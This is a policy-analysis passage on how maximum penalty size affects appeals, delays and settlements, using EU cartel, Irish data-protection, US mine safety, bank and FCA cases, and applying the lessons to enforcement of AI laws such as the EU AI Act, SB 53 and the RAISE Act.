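In 2006 the Commission published more detailed guidelines on how it sets fines. Hüschelrath and Smuda estimated that groups fined under the new guidelines were 54 percentage points less likely to appeal than groups fined under the 1998 version. They think companies saw less reason to challenge a calculation they could follow. If the estimate were right, publishing a clear method would offset the increase in the likelihood of appeal from adding more than €200 million to a fine.

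The estimated drop in appeals under the Commission's new guidelines is almost certainly too large. The study covered only appeals that the courts had finally decided by February 2014. Appeals took 49 months on average, so one filed in early 2010 would typically have only just been included, and most later ones would have been missing. Companies that accepted their fines were included whatever the year. The missing appeals are mainly from the years in which the Commission applied the new guidelines, so appeals in those years look rarer than they were.

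This can substantially distort the result. Suppose the Commission fines 100 groups in 2010 and 50 of them appeal, the same rate as before. If 40 of those appeals are still undecided when the researchers finish collecting data, the sample contains only the other 60 groups, 10 of which appealed. The appeal rate seems to have fallen from 50% to 17%, although companies appealed just as often.

The Commission also introduced a settlement procedure in 2008, and companies that settle rarely appeal. That would lower the appeal rate in the later years whether or not the guidelines were clearer.

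A real effect is still plausible, because errors in the calculation were a common reason for successful appeals, and the ICO's unpublished formula was one of British Airways' main objections. But the data cannot show whether the true effect was 40 points, five or none. The courts have long since decided the missing appeals, so researchers could now repeat the study with complete data.

The missing appeals probably distort the other results. The true share of groups that appealed must be higher than half. If appeals against the largest fines took the longest, the study understates how strongly the size of a fine affects the decision to appeal.

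### Unpaid data protection fines in Ireland

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists 35 entries from April 2020 to April 2026, totalling €4.04 billion. The regulator had collected about €20 million of that, or 0.5%. The table groups the entries by size.

| Size of fine | Entries | Collected | Under appeal | Awaiting court confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1m | 23 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
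| €5m to €20m | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| €90m or more | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The formula predicts this pattern, but the groups differ in more than the size of their fines. Most of the small fines went to Irish public bodies, banks and local companies, while all ten of the large ones went to Meta, TikTok or LinkedIn, which can afford years of litigation over almost any sum.

Among technology platforms, the size of a fine is less closely tied to whether the company contests it. Twitter paid €450,000 and Meta paid €17 million, while WhatsApp, which Meta owns, is contesting €5.5 million. In November 2026 the dating app Tinder went to court over an €11 million fine, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026). WhatsApp had more at stake than €5.5 million, because its case raised much the same question as a €390 million decision against Facebook and Instagram, namely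 whether a company can rely on its terms of service to justify using personal data.

An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the regulator applies to the Circuit Court for confirmation, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the regulator cannot collect anything until the case is over. Fines under appeal total €4.02 billion. Unless a court adds interest, if the companies can earn 5% a year on that money, they gain about €200 million for each year the cases last, ten times what the regulator has collected since 2020.

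Appeals can last for years. WhatsApp's €225 million fine, issued in August 2021, was still under appeal in April 2026. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the parties were still arguing over preliminary issues, which had reached the Supreme Court (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). The regulator told The Irish Times that many of the fines depend on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). One difficult point of law can therefore hold up several fines at once.

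Appeals are only part of the delay. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a €403 million fine on Google in September 2026, after an inquiry into location data that it had opened in February 2020. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported that Google had challenged the fine by early November. The inquiry had already taken six and a half years, longer than a typical EU cartel appeal.

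Most of the regulator's unpaid fines are delayed rather than lost, so the 0.5% collection rate makes the problem look worse than it is. By September 2026 its fines had reached about €4.5 billion and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The regulator considers none of the fines uncollectable, and it has begun to win in court. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine in early June 2026, about 13 months after the regulator imposed it.

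At a discount rate of 5% a year, paying a fine six years late reduces its cost in today's money by about a quarter. A fine ten times as large, paid six years late, therefore still costs more than seven times as much as the smaller fine paid at once.

TikTok's case also shows that the fine may not be the main thing a company is fighting over. The regulator had ordered TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China, and the court told the regulator to reconsider that order. TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime. Stanciuc considers the order more important to TikTok commercially than the fine. An order to restrict or withdraw a model would probably also matter more to a frontier AI developer than a fine, and the developer would have a strong reason to contest it even if the maximum fine were small.

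### Paying before the appeal

EU competition law removes most of the gain from delay. Under the EU's founding treaties, a court challenge does not suspend a Commission decision. A company that appeals against a cartel fine must normally pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, and interest builds up on a guaranteed fine. If the company wins, the Commission returns any provisional payment with interest.

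Half of the groups in cartel cases appealed although they could gain little by postponing the fine, so most of them presumably expected a reduction. Hüschelrath and Smuda suggest that groups short of cash appealed to avoid paying at once. A bank guarantee would let them do that, but banks charge for guarantees and may refuse one to a company in trouble.

Cartel members may also have wanted to delay claims from overcharged customers, who often wait for the Commission's decision to become final before they sue. British groups were about 25 points less likely to appeal, although Britain was then the easiest place in the EU for customers to win damages. Hüschelrath and Smuda had expected the opposite. They suggest that British groups appealed less because interest on cartel damages in Britain runs from the date of the loss, so a company that delays ends up owing more. They proposed this explanation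 only after seeing the result, but it is consistent with the formula, in which a delay that costs the firm interest is worth little.

The treaty rule also covers fines under Article 101 of the AI Act. If the Commission fined Alphabet €1 billion, Alphabet would have to pay or guarantee the fine while it appealed. The AI Office should therefore be able to avoid the Irish regulator's position, however high the maximum fine. It would still face appeals that companies bring because they expect to win, and these increase with the size of the fine and the uncertainty of the law.

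The rule is harder on small developers. A laboratory with €20 million in annual revenue might be unable to pay a €15 million fine or obtain a guarantee for it, and so might have to give up a good appeal or close. EU judges can suspend payment in exceptional cases, but the company has to show that paying would cause it serious and irreparable damage.

In California and New York, a developer owes no penalty until the Attorney General has won in court. The developer can therefore put off paying until the trial ends, but with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a 5% return on the unpaid money would earn it only about $50,000 a year for each violation, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit.

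### American mine penalties after 2006

Large fines on large companies produce a few long cases. US mine safety enforcement is an example of what can happen when a regulator raises thousands of small penalties at once.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects every American mine. When an inspector issues a citation for a violation, MSHA proposes a penalty, which the mine's operator can contest before an independent tribunal, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. In the first half of 2006, accidents at three coal mines in West Virginia and Kentucky killed 19 miners. Congress responded in June with the MINER Act, which set minimum penalties of $2,000 and $4,000 for some serious violations and created a maximum of $220,000 for "flagrant" ones. In March 2007 MSHA also revised its penalty tables, raising the penalties for most other violations.

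Main (2010), in *Statement of Joseph A. Main*, told Congress how operators had reacted. Joseph Main had become head of MSHA four months earlier.

| Year | Violations cited | Penalties proposed | Share of violations contested | Share of penalty money contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | $24.9m | 6% | 29% |
| 2006 | 140,000 | $35.1m | 7% | 35% |
| 2007 | 145,000 | $74.5m | 15% | 54% |
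| 2008 | 174,000 | $194.2m | 24% | 69% |
| 2009 | 175,000 | $141.2m | 27% | 66% |

The average proposed penalty rose from about $195 in 2005 to about $800 in 2009, and the contest rate rose from 6% to 27%. Operators chose to contest the larger penalties, which averaged roughly $2,000 in 2009, compared with less than $400 for the penalties they accepted. These averages are approximate because MSHA proposes some penalties in the year after the violation.

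The tribunal could not keep up in 2009, when operators contested 46,526 citations and only 20,393 contested citations became final. By February 2010 about 82,000 violations and $210 million in penalties were pending. The average time from citation to resolution rose from 374 days for contested cases that ended in 2006 to 587 days for those that ended in 2009. Main told Congress that the backlog had severely reduced the deterrent value of penalties.

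His figures support a less pessimistic reading. Operators left about $48 million of the penalties that MSHA proposed in 2009 uncontested, nearly twice the total it had proposed in 2005. Even if they had escaped every penalty they contested, they would have owed about $275 per violation, up from $195 before the increase. In fact, MSHA and the tribunal threw out only about 0.5% of citations a year. Most disputes concerned how serious the violation was and how negligent the operator had been, which determine the size of the penalty.

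Mine deaths fell from 76 in 2006 to 35 in 2009, then the lowest number on record. The miners' union credited the tougher law, and the industry credited its own safety programmes. MSHA had hired many more inspectors in those years, and the recession cut production, so the higher penalties may explain only part of the fall. But the backlog did not stop deaths from falling. Operators had to correct each hazard by the inspector's deadline even if an appeal delayed payment of the penalty.

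### Why operators contested more often

At the same hearing, Bruce Watzman of the National Mining Association, which represents operators, blamed the rise in contests mainly on MSHA's own policies (House Committee on Education and Labor, *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases*, 2010). Until 2008 an operator could discuss a citation with MSHA in an informal conference before the agency set a penalty, and many disputes ended there. MSHA moved the staff who ran these conferences to inspections in late 2007 and formally suspended most conferences in February 2008. One operator's 200 pending conference requests all went to the tribunal. MSHA restored conferences in March 2009, but only for operators who had formally contested the penalty.

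Watzman also argued that inexperienced inspectors were writing poor citations. More than half of the coal inspectors had joined since July 2006. He pointed out that MSHA had abolished a flat penalty for minor violations, which operators had rarely contested.

The committee's chairman, George Miller, replied that contests had begun to climb the year before the policy changed. The contest rate rose from 7% to 15% in 2007, when the new penalty tables took effect and before MSHA formally suspended the conferences. Watzman answered that MSHA had already stopped scheduling most conferences during 2007. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the new penalties from the effect of losing the conferences by date.

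The subject of the disputes is better evidence that money mattered. Operators seldom denied the violation and usually argued about the factors that determined the size of the penalty, which were worth disputing only after penalties rose. The end of the conferences probably explains much of the volume after 2007, because disputes that the two sides would once have settled there went to the tribunal instead. Had the conferences continued, the higher penalties would have burdened the tribunal much less.

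Operators also had good reason to expect to pay less if they contested a penalty. Over 90% of the tribunal's cases ended in settlements, and Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers of America, said that MSHA's lawyers and the tribunal's judges routinely reduced penalties. They almost never raised one. An operator therefore risked little by contesting every violation, and a few contested nearly all of theirs. Ten corporations accounted for 39% of the contested violations in the backlog.

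### Delayed action against repeat offenders

The backlog did more harm to MSHA's power to withdraw miners than to its fines. When a mine shows a pattern of serious violations, MSHA can order miners out of any area where an inspector finds another one, which stops production there. Under the rules at the time, MSHA counted only violations that had become final, so an operator could avoid a pattern finding by contesting its citations, even with a weak case. Miller said that 48 mines with more than 6,000 miners would probably have faced tougher sanctions without the delay.

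Warnings seem to have worked well. According to Miller, mines that MSHA notified of a possible pattern of violations cut their serious violations by 72%, though some of that improvement would have happened anyway because MSHA chose mines at their worst. But the threat of a shutdown was evidently a stronger reason to contest a citation than a $2,000 penalty, and it applied whether penalties were high or low. Higher penalties made delays worse by filling the tribunal's docket, so each contest gave the operator more time.

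MSHA and the tribunal planned several remedies. Main planned to restore the conferences held before MSHA proposed a penalty, give operators an estimate of the amount, and have repeat offenders' cases heard first. He was also considering company-wide settlements and a discount for operators that did not contest their penalties. The tribunal's chairman, Mary Lu Jordan, planned to increase the number of judges from 10 to 18 and simplify the procedure for easy cases. The tribunal forecast that, without more money, it would have 47,000 pending cases by 2020.

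That forecast did not come true. Six weeks after the hearing, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and in July 2010 Congress provided extra money to work through the backlog. The number of pending cases fell well below its peak over the next few years. More judges and simpler procedures helped, but the coal industry was also shrinking, so there were fewer mines to inspect and fewer citations to contest. In 2013 MSHA changed its rules so that it could count violations as soon as inspectors cited them, which removed much of the incentive to contest citations just to cause delay.

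New York's RAISE Act could create a similar incentive on a much smaller scale. Its maximum penalty triples after a first violation. If courts count only violations they have already confirmed, a developer that contests its first case for four years would face the lower maximum for any violations it committed in the meantime.

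## How large maximum penalties affect settlements

A regulator and a firm can avoid years of appeals by agreeing on a penalty before a contested decision. Settling usually saves both money, and the firm typically pays less than the regulator could have ordered. A higher maximum penalty can make settlement easier, because the firm risks more by refusing, or harder, because the two sides have more to disagree about.

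### The bargaining range

A regulator should accept no less than the penalty it expects to win in a contested case, minus the legal costs it would save by settling. A firm should pay no more than the penalty it expects in a contested case, plus its own legal costs. The amounts in between are the bargaining range, and if the regulator's minimum is above the firm's maximum, no deal is possible. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) surveys research on civil lawsuits, where the same reasoning applies. In one model it describes, a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by at least the combined legal costs of both sides.

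The table uses invented figures. When the fine rises tenfold, the regulator's legal costs rise from €0.5 million to €2 million and the firm's from €1 million to €5 million.

| | Fine of €10m | Fine of €100m |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides think the regulator has a 60% chance** | | |
| Regulator's minimum | €5.5m | €58m |
| Firm's maximum | €7m | €65m |
| Bargaining range | €1.5m | €7m |
| **The regulator thinks 60%, the firm thinks 50%** | | |
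| Regulator's minimum | €5.5m | €58m |
| Firm's maximum | €6m | €55m |
| Bargaining range | €0.5m | none |

When the two sides agree about the odds, the larger fine widens the range of settlements both would accept, because they save more by staying out of court. When they disagree by ten percentage points, the smaller fine leaves room for a deal, but the larger one leaves them €3 million apart. In general, talks fail when the disagreement about the odds, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the combined legal costs. With these figures, the two sides can differ by up to 15 points over a €10 million fine and still settle, but by only 7 points over a €100 million fine.

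A larger fine instead widens the settlement range if the firm is more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the firm thinks that chance is 70%, the range for the €100 million fine is €17 million wide. A firm that dislikes risk will also pay more than its expected loss to settle, and a small laboratory that a fine could bankrupt might accept almost any settlement it can afford.

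These calculations use the fine each side expects after a contested decision, which may be far below the maximum. But a high maximum gives the two sides more room to disagree about the size of the fine, as well as the odds. Under California's SB 53, their expected fines for a single violation can differ by at most $1 million. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission might expect a fine of 1% of Alphabet's turnover while Alphabet expects 0.1%, a difference of about €2.7 billion. In a bargaining model by Friedman and Wittman (2003), a trial is less likely when the range of possible judgments is narrower or trial costs are higher.

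Legal costs can offset some of this. Depoorter and De Mot (2022), in *Optimism & Expenditures*, point out that people who believe they have a lot at stake spend more on the case, so they can save more by settling. By this reasoning, even excessive optimism can sometimes widen the bargaining range.

### When the firm knows more than the regulator

Settlement talks can also fail because only the firm knows how strong the case against it is. For example, a developer knows what its internal safety tests found, and the regulator may not. Landeo describes a model by Lucian Bebchuk in which the less informed side makes a single demand, and the other side accepts it or goes to court. In that model, raising the potential award makes a trial more likely.

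Suppose half of the developers under investigation have a weak defence and an 80% chance of losing in court, and the other half have a strong defence and a 20% chance of losing. The regulator can't tell them apart and wants to collect as much as possible after legal costs. Going to court costs the regulator €0.5 million and the developer €1 million. If the fine is €2 million, the regulator does best to demand €1.4 million, which every developer will accept. If the fine is €10 million, the highest demand that every developer would accept is €3 million. The regulator collects more, an average of €5.25 million per developer after legal costs, by demanding €9 million and going to court against the half with a strong defence, who refuse to pay it.

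A regulator whose main aim is quick compliance might still make the lower demand. It could also reduce the problem by learning more before it opens talks, because a developer that has already handed over its test results has less private knowledge to bargain with.

### Experiments with caps on damages

At least 30 American states have limited the damages people can recover in lawsuits, according to Linda Babcock and Greg Pogarsky's *Damage caps and settlement* (1999). Babcock and Pogarsky ran two experiments, which Landeo describes, to test how such caps affect settlement.

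In the first experiment, students on negotiation courses played the two sides of a lawsuit by a pedestrian who had fallen through a street vent and wanted $1 million for pain and suffering. Both sides read the same evidence. They had four rounds, totaling 20 minutes, to agree, and each failed round cost them $10,000 in legal fees. If they still disagreed, the outcome was the award a real judge had chosen after reading the same file. In half of the negotiations, the law limited the award to $250,000, well below the value of the claim. Pairs with the cap settled more often, and the two sides' predictions of the judge's award were closer together.

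In the second experiment, the injuries were less serious and the cap was $1 million, far above the $325,000 the judge had awarded. Pairs with the cap settled less often than pairs without one, their predictions were further apart, and those who settled agreed on larger sums, even though a cap that high should have made no difference.

Landeo attributes this to people's tendencies to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour and to adjust their estimates towards any prominent number. In the second experiment, the $1 million cap was such a number, and the plaintiffs had more reason than the defendants to be drawn to it. In a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers inferred that a single cap would encourage settlement in big cases and discourage it in small ones.

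A turnover-based ceiling could also make small cases hard to settle if AI Office staff start negotiating from the ceiling and the company's lawyers start from zero. Alphabet's €9 billion ceiling, for example, applies even to a late document, for which the likely fine might be a few million euros.

The experiments are limited evidence for this. They compared a cap with no cap, so they don't show what happens when a legislature raises a maximum from €10 million to €10 billion. The participants were students who negotiated once, whereas the Commission's lawyers and a developer's lawyers would know how courts had treated earlier fines. But experience may not help much. Landeo cites field studies in which teachers' unions, school boards and bankruptcy lawyers all judged their own side too kindly.

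Researchers have also tried to correct the bias. Explaining it to negotiators did not work, and neither did asking them to write an essay in favour of their opponent. But when they had to list the weaknesses of their own case, their predictions moved closer together and more of them settled. A regulator could ask its lawyers to do this before making an offer, at almost no cost.

### Severe sanctions held in reserve

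A high maximum penalty might lead to more agreement even if the regulator never imposes it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), building on Braithwaite's earlier paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. They described enforcement as a pyramid, with most enforcement happening at the base, where the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down.

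The theory assumes that most firms obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that some obey only when it benefits them. Persuasion alone lets the self-interested firms cheat, while routine punishment alienates the law-abiding ones and uses up resources in litigation. In Braithwaite's example, a highly punitive mining inspectorate would "spend more time in court than in mines". American mine regulators came close to that after 2007, when higher penalties led operators to contest tens of thousands of citations.

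Braithwaite argued that the taller a regulator's pyramid of sanctions, the more pressure firms face to settle matters at its base. But the sanctions in between are just as important as the one at the top. He gave the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. That sanction is so drastic that the regulator can use it only for extraordinary offences, so firms have little reason to fear it in ordinary cases.

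Braithwaite's evidence came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group, which he called "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The central bank could take over other banks, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. He acknowledged that the data couldn't show whether these agencies were more effective than the others. He later narrowed his theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, arguing from evidence on political conflict that the threat of violence at the top of a pyramid can backfire.

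The four AI laws differ more in their range of enforcement steps than in their maximum penalties. The Commission has many steps between informal dialogue and the withdrawal of a model, whereas South Korea has little more than a corrective order backed by a very small fine, and California can only sue. By Braithwaite's reasoning, the Commission should find it easier than the other regulators to get companies to comply by sending a letter.

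Starting with persuasion makes less sense when delay is dangerous. If a developer is about to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator can't spend a year working up to stronger measures.

Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of cartel enforcement in Australia, argues that a regulator can escape the deterrence trap, where firms can't afford a fine large enough to deter them, by persuading them that the conduct is morally wrong as well as costly. This works only if politicians and the public support the law. Where they don't, firms see the regulator's condemnation as unfair, become less committed to obeying the law in the long run, and lobby to weaken the regulator. Most regulators then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law leniently.

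Parker's argument is more about whether firms see enforcement as fair than about the size of fines. In later research on the Australian competition regulator, she found that firms that saw the regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair improved their attitudes as well as their behaviour, but only a minority of firms saw it that way. Her findings don't support a low maximum penalty, but they do imply that a regulator would provoke resistance if it threatened a fine of billions over a breach that the industry regards as a paperwork matter.

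### Settlements in EU cartel cases

In June 2008 the European Commission introduced a settlement procedure for cartels. The Commission decides whether to offer it and shows the companies its main evidence and the likely range of fines. A company that admits liability and gives up some procedural rights, such as full access to the file and an oral hearing, gets a 10% lower fine and can still appeal. *The settlement procedure in the European Commission's cartel cases* (Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, 2017) compares 84 cartel cases that the Commission decided between 2000 and 2014 and estimates that settling shortened an investigation by about 8.7 months.

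Hellwig, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger (2017), in *Settlements and Appeals in the European Commission's Cartel Cases*, used data on 575 groups of companies to estimate how the option to settle affected appeals. Before settlement was available, 63% of groups appealed. Afterwards 26% did, including only one of the 62 groups that settled. But the cartels in the second period had not lasted as long and involved almost no repeat offenders, so comparing the two rates could mislead.

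Hellwig and colleagues therefore estimated how many groups would have appealed if the procedure had never existed. Using the 426 groups from the earlier period, they measured how the likelihood of an appeal varied with the size of the fine, the number of firms in the group, whether it had reported the cartel, and other characteristics. They then applied the results to the 149 groups that the Commission fined between 2011 and 2015, and counted any group with a predicted likelihood above 50% as an appeal. The groups filed 38 appeals, 43 fewer than the 81 predicted. This is the 53% reduction for which the study is known.

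The true effect is probably smaller. The table splits the figures between groups that settled and groups that didn't, using the shares Hellwig and colleagues report.

| Groups fined in 2011–15 | Number | Predicted appeals | Actual appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 62 | 31 | 1 |
| Did not settle | 87 | about 50 | about 37 |
| All | 149 | 81 | 38 |

About 13 of the 43 missing appeals belong to groups that didn't settle. To explain these, Hellwig and colleagues suggest that the mix of firms had changed in ways the model missed, or that appeals were becoming rarer anyway. Without those 13, the reduction is 30 appeals, or 37% of the predicted total. The 50% rule also inflates the predictions. It gives roughly 15% more appeals than companies filed even in the earlier period, which the researchers used to build the model.

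The choice of cases also matters because the Commission prefers to offer settlement where there are few companies and most have already cooperated, and such companies were less likely to appeal anyway. The model adjusts for some of these differences but can't account for the Commission's private judgement about who would accept. A reduction in appeals of about a third seems a reasonable estimate, which is still large for a 10% discount.

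Large fines didn't prevent these settlements. The groups that settled had an average fine of €37 million, compared with €31 million for all groups in the same period. A percentage discount is worth proportionally as much in a big case as in a small one. But a company with strong arguments should refuse to settle if it expects a court to cut its fine by more than 10%, after legal costs. In 2013 several banks settled a case about rigging the Euribor interest rate, while Crédit Agricole, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase refused. The Commission fined those three in 2016, and they went to court.

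### Arthur Andersen and deferred prosecution

American prosecutors have had a sanction they considered too severe to use, which was a felony conviction rather than a large fine. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed the year before. The judge fined it $500,000. But a firm with a felony conviction could not audit listed companies, and clients had been leaving since the indictment. Andersen gave up its audit work within months, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

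Prosecutors came to rely much more on deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges but promise to drop them after a set period, often three years, if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and improves its controls. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. Federal prosecutors had made only a few agreements of either kind with companies in the 1990s. The law professor Brandon Garrett counted about 250 between 2001 and 2012.

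The fear that criminal charges would destroy another firm like Arthur Andersen was probably exaggerated. The Enron scandal had already badly damaged Andersen's reputation, which an auditor depends on. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for listed companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to control money laundering and had broken American sanctions. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through it. HSBC paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, under a deferred prosecution agreement. Lanny Breuer, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that a prosecution would probably have cost the bank its American licence and destabilised the banking system. Three months later the Attorney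 General, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute. In 2016 congressional investigators reported that the department's leaders had rejected a recommendation from their own money-laundering specialists to prosecute HSBC.

The bargaining model helps to explain why a severe sanction makes a settlement more likely but may still produce a weak penalty. In the first table's example of a €100 million fine, the regulator puts its chance of winning at 60% and will accept no less than €58 million. If winning would also harm customers and markets, and the regulator values that harm at €50 million, its minimum falls to €28 million. The firm will still pay up to €65 million, so a settlement is almost certain, but a firm that knows the regulator wants to avoid that harm can hold out for a low figure.

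American prosecutors worried about the harm that would follow if HSBC lost its licence. The bank could easily pay $1.9 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would not put most large AI developers out of business, and under the AI laws it does not automatically lead to a ban. An order to withdraw a widely used model is a closer parallel, since it could disrupt millions of users and businesses. The Commission might hesitate to issue that order for the same reasons that prosecutors hesitated to prosecute HSBC.

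Later cases weakened the claim that large banks can't survive a conviction. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and regulators let both keep their American licences. In October 2024 TD Bank became the largest bank in American history to plead guilty to failures in its money-laundering controls. It paid about $3.1 billion to several authorities, and its banking regulator capped its American retail banks at $434 billion in assets. Prosecutors obtained the conviction because they and the regulators had found a way to punish the bank without closing it. The cap is the sort of middle step that Braithwaite thought a regulator needs.

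### American practice up to 2026

The government's handling of Boeing shows how weak a deferred prosecution agreement can be when a company breaks it. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to defer a charge that it had misled safety officials about the 737 MAX, after two crashes of the aircraft had killed 346 people. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by not improving its compliance programme enough. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department made a non-prosecution agreement instead. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He doubted that dismissal served the public interest but thought the law gave him little power to refuse.

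The department also made settlement terms more generous. In May 2025 its Criminal Division revised its policy on companies that report their own crimes. A company that reports, cooperates and repairs the damage can expect prosecutors to decline to prosecute if there are no aggravating circumstances. If it narrowly misses those conditions, it can receive a non-prosecution agreement and a fine up to 75% below the bottom of the normal range. In March 2026 the department adopted a common policy for corporate criminal cases across nearly all of its offices, except for antitrust cases, which have their own leniency programme.

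A 75% reduction makes the maximum penalty a poor guide to what a cooperative company will pay. It also widens the gap between cooperating and fighting. If the normal fine is $400 million, a company that qualifies pays $100 million and saves $300 million, whereas it would save only $3 million on a normal fine of $4 million. A high maximum therefore gives prosecutors more to offer, as long as companies believe prosecutors would impose a large fine on a company that refused.

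### Settlement discounts in British finance

Since 2005 Britain's financial regulator has taken 30% off the penalty of a firm that settles early. In March 2010 the regulator, then called the Financial Services Authority, adopted a new method under which the calculation of a firm's penalty could start from up to 20% of its revenue from the business in which the breach occurred. It expected that fines might triple.

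Total fines rose from about £35 million in 2009 to £1.47 billion in 2014. Most of the 2014 total came in November, when the successor agency, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to stop traders from trying to manipulate foreign exchange rates. All five settled early, and the discount for doing so saved them almost £480 million.

The much larger fines evidently did not stop banks from settling. Refusing would have saved a bank money only if a tribunal cut the penalty by more than 30% after legal costs, so the bank would have had to expect a cut that large. Banks also deal with the FCA every day and need its approval for new business and senior appointments, which gives them other reasons to settle. American and Swiss authorities were punishing some of the same banks at the same time, which made contesting the FCA's penalty less attractive.

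Individuals have been more willing than firms to contest penalties. Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, challenged a £1.8 million fine and a ban from senior posts over misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and cut the fine to £1.1 million. The ban and the damage to his reputation probably mattered more to Staley than the money, and a 30% discount for settling reduces only the fine.

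Some firms do fight penalties. Barclays spent years disputing the FCA's findings about its emergency fundraising from Qatar in 2008. It dropped the challenge in November 2024 and paid £40 million, down from the £50 million the regulator had decided on two years before. The fundraising took place before the new penalty rules, so the case isn't evidence that those rules made firms more combative. No clean comparison isolates the rules' effect, because over the same years the financial crisis and the trading scandals changed the kind of case the regulator brought.

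In 2017 the FCA abolished its smaller discounts for settling late. It also let firms admit the facts and the breach, dispute only the size of the fine, and still get the full 30% settlement discount. When a high maximum leaves the two sides far apart on the amount, this arrangement settles the rest of the case, so the regulator can order improvements without waiting for a tribunal.

### The cost of settling

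Settlement discounts reduce the expected penalty unless the regulator uses the time it saves to catch more violations. With a 10% discount, the regulator has to penalize about 11% more violations to keep the expected penalty the same. With a 30% discount it needs 43% more, and with 75% it needs four times as many. Hellwig and colleagues think the Commission could easily make up for its 10% discount. The larger American reductions are harder to offset, although companies that report themselves also reveal violations that prosecutors would never have found.

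Settlements also leave the law unclear. American companies have settled nearly all foreign bribery cases, so courts have seldom ruled on what the main statute means, and lawyers base their advice largely on what prosecutors have accepted before. The problem is worse for frontier AI law because it is new. If the first dozen cases about "systemic risk" end in settlements, other developers will learn what particular companies agreed to pay but not what the law requires. The two sides in the next case will then be more likely to disagree about who would win in court.

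When a case settles, the public may learn little about what happened. Settled EU cartel decisions are shorter than contested ones, and Hellwig and colleagues warn that this makes it harder for customers to claim damages. Under HSBC's agreement, an independent monitor reported on the bank's progress. When a member of the public asked to read the report, a trial judge ordered the release of an edited version, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. In 2011 another judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve Citigroup's $285 million settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, because the bank had admitted nothing and he had no facts to judge the deal's fairness by. An appeals court overruled him in 2014, holding that trials are primarily about truth, while settlements are "primarily about pragmatism".

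Secrecy does more harm in AI safety than in a dispute over past trading. If a developer settles a case about a dangerous failure in its tests and the details stay confidential, other developers can't check their own models for the same fault. A regulator can avoid some of this harm by offering the settlement discount only if the facts are published, but firms may then demand a larger discount, because admitted facts help people who want to sue them.

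Companies can also treat a settlement as an ordinary business expense, and tax law can reduce its cost. American companies can't deduct fines from their taxable income, but they can often deduct restitution. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed in 2015 to pay $20.8 billion, and the consumer group U.S. PIRG calculated that BP could deduct $15.3 billion. Congress tightened the rule in 2017, and companies can now deduct only sums that the settlement identifies as restitution or as the cost of coming into compliance. At the current 21% tax rate, $100 million labelled as restitution costs a company $79 million, while a $100 million fine costs it the full amount. Companies therefore have a reason to bargain over the labels as well as the total, and a regulator that cares mainly about the headline figure may accept the labels a company wants.

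## Why heavier penalties require stricter procedure

Legal systems give a fuller hearing to someone who faces punishment than to someone who only has to pay compensation or correct a fault. A firm that refuses to settle can insist on that hearing, so a regulator with strong evidence and a willingness to litigate can still take years to collect a heavy penalty. Whether a higher maximum lengthens the process depends on how severe a punishment must be to trigger the extra safeguards. If even very light punishments trigger them, every serious fine already does, and raising the maximum from millions to billions adds little delay.

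### Jury trials for civil penalties

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal "suits at common law" over more than $20. In 2010 Congress allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to seek penalties from anyone in its own hearings, without a jury. The SEC used this power against George Jarkesy, whose two investment funds had raised about $24 million from 120 investors. It accused him of misleading them and in 2020 ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000.

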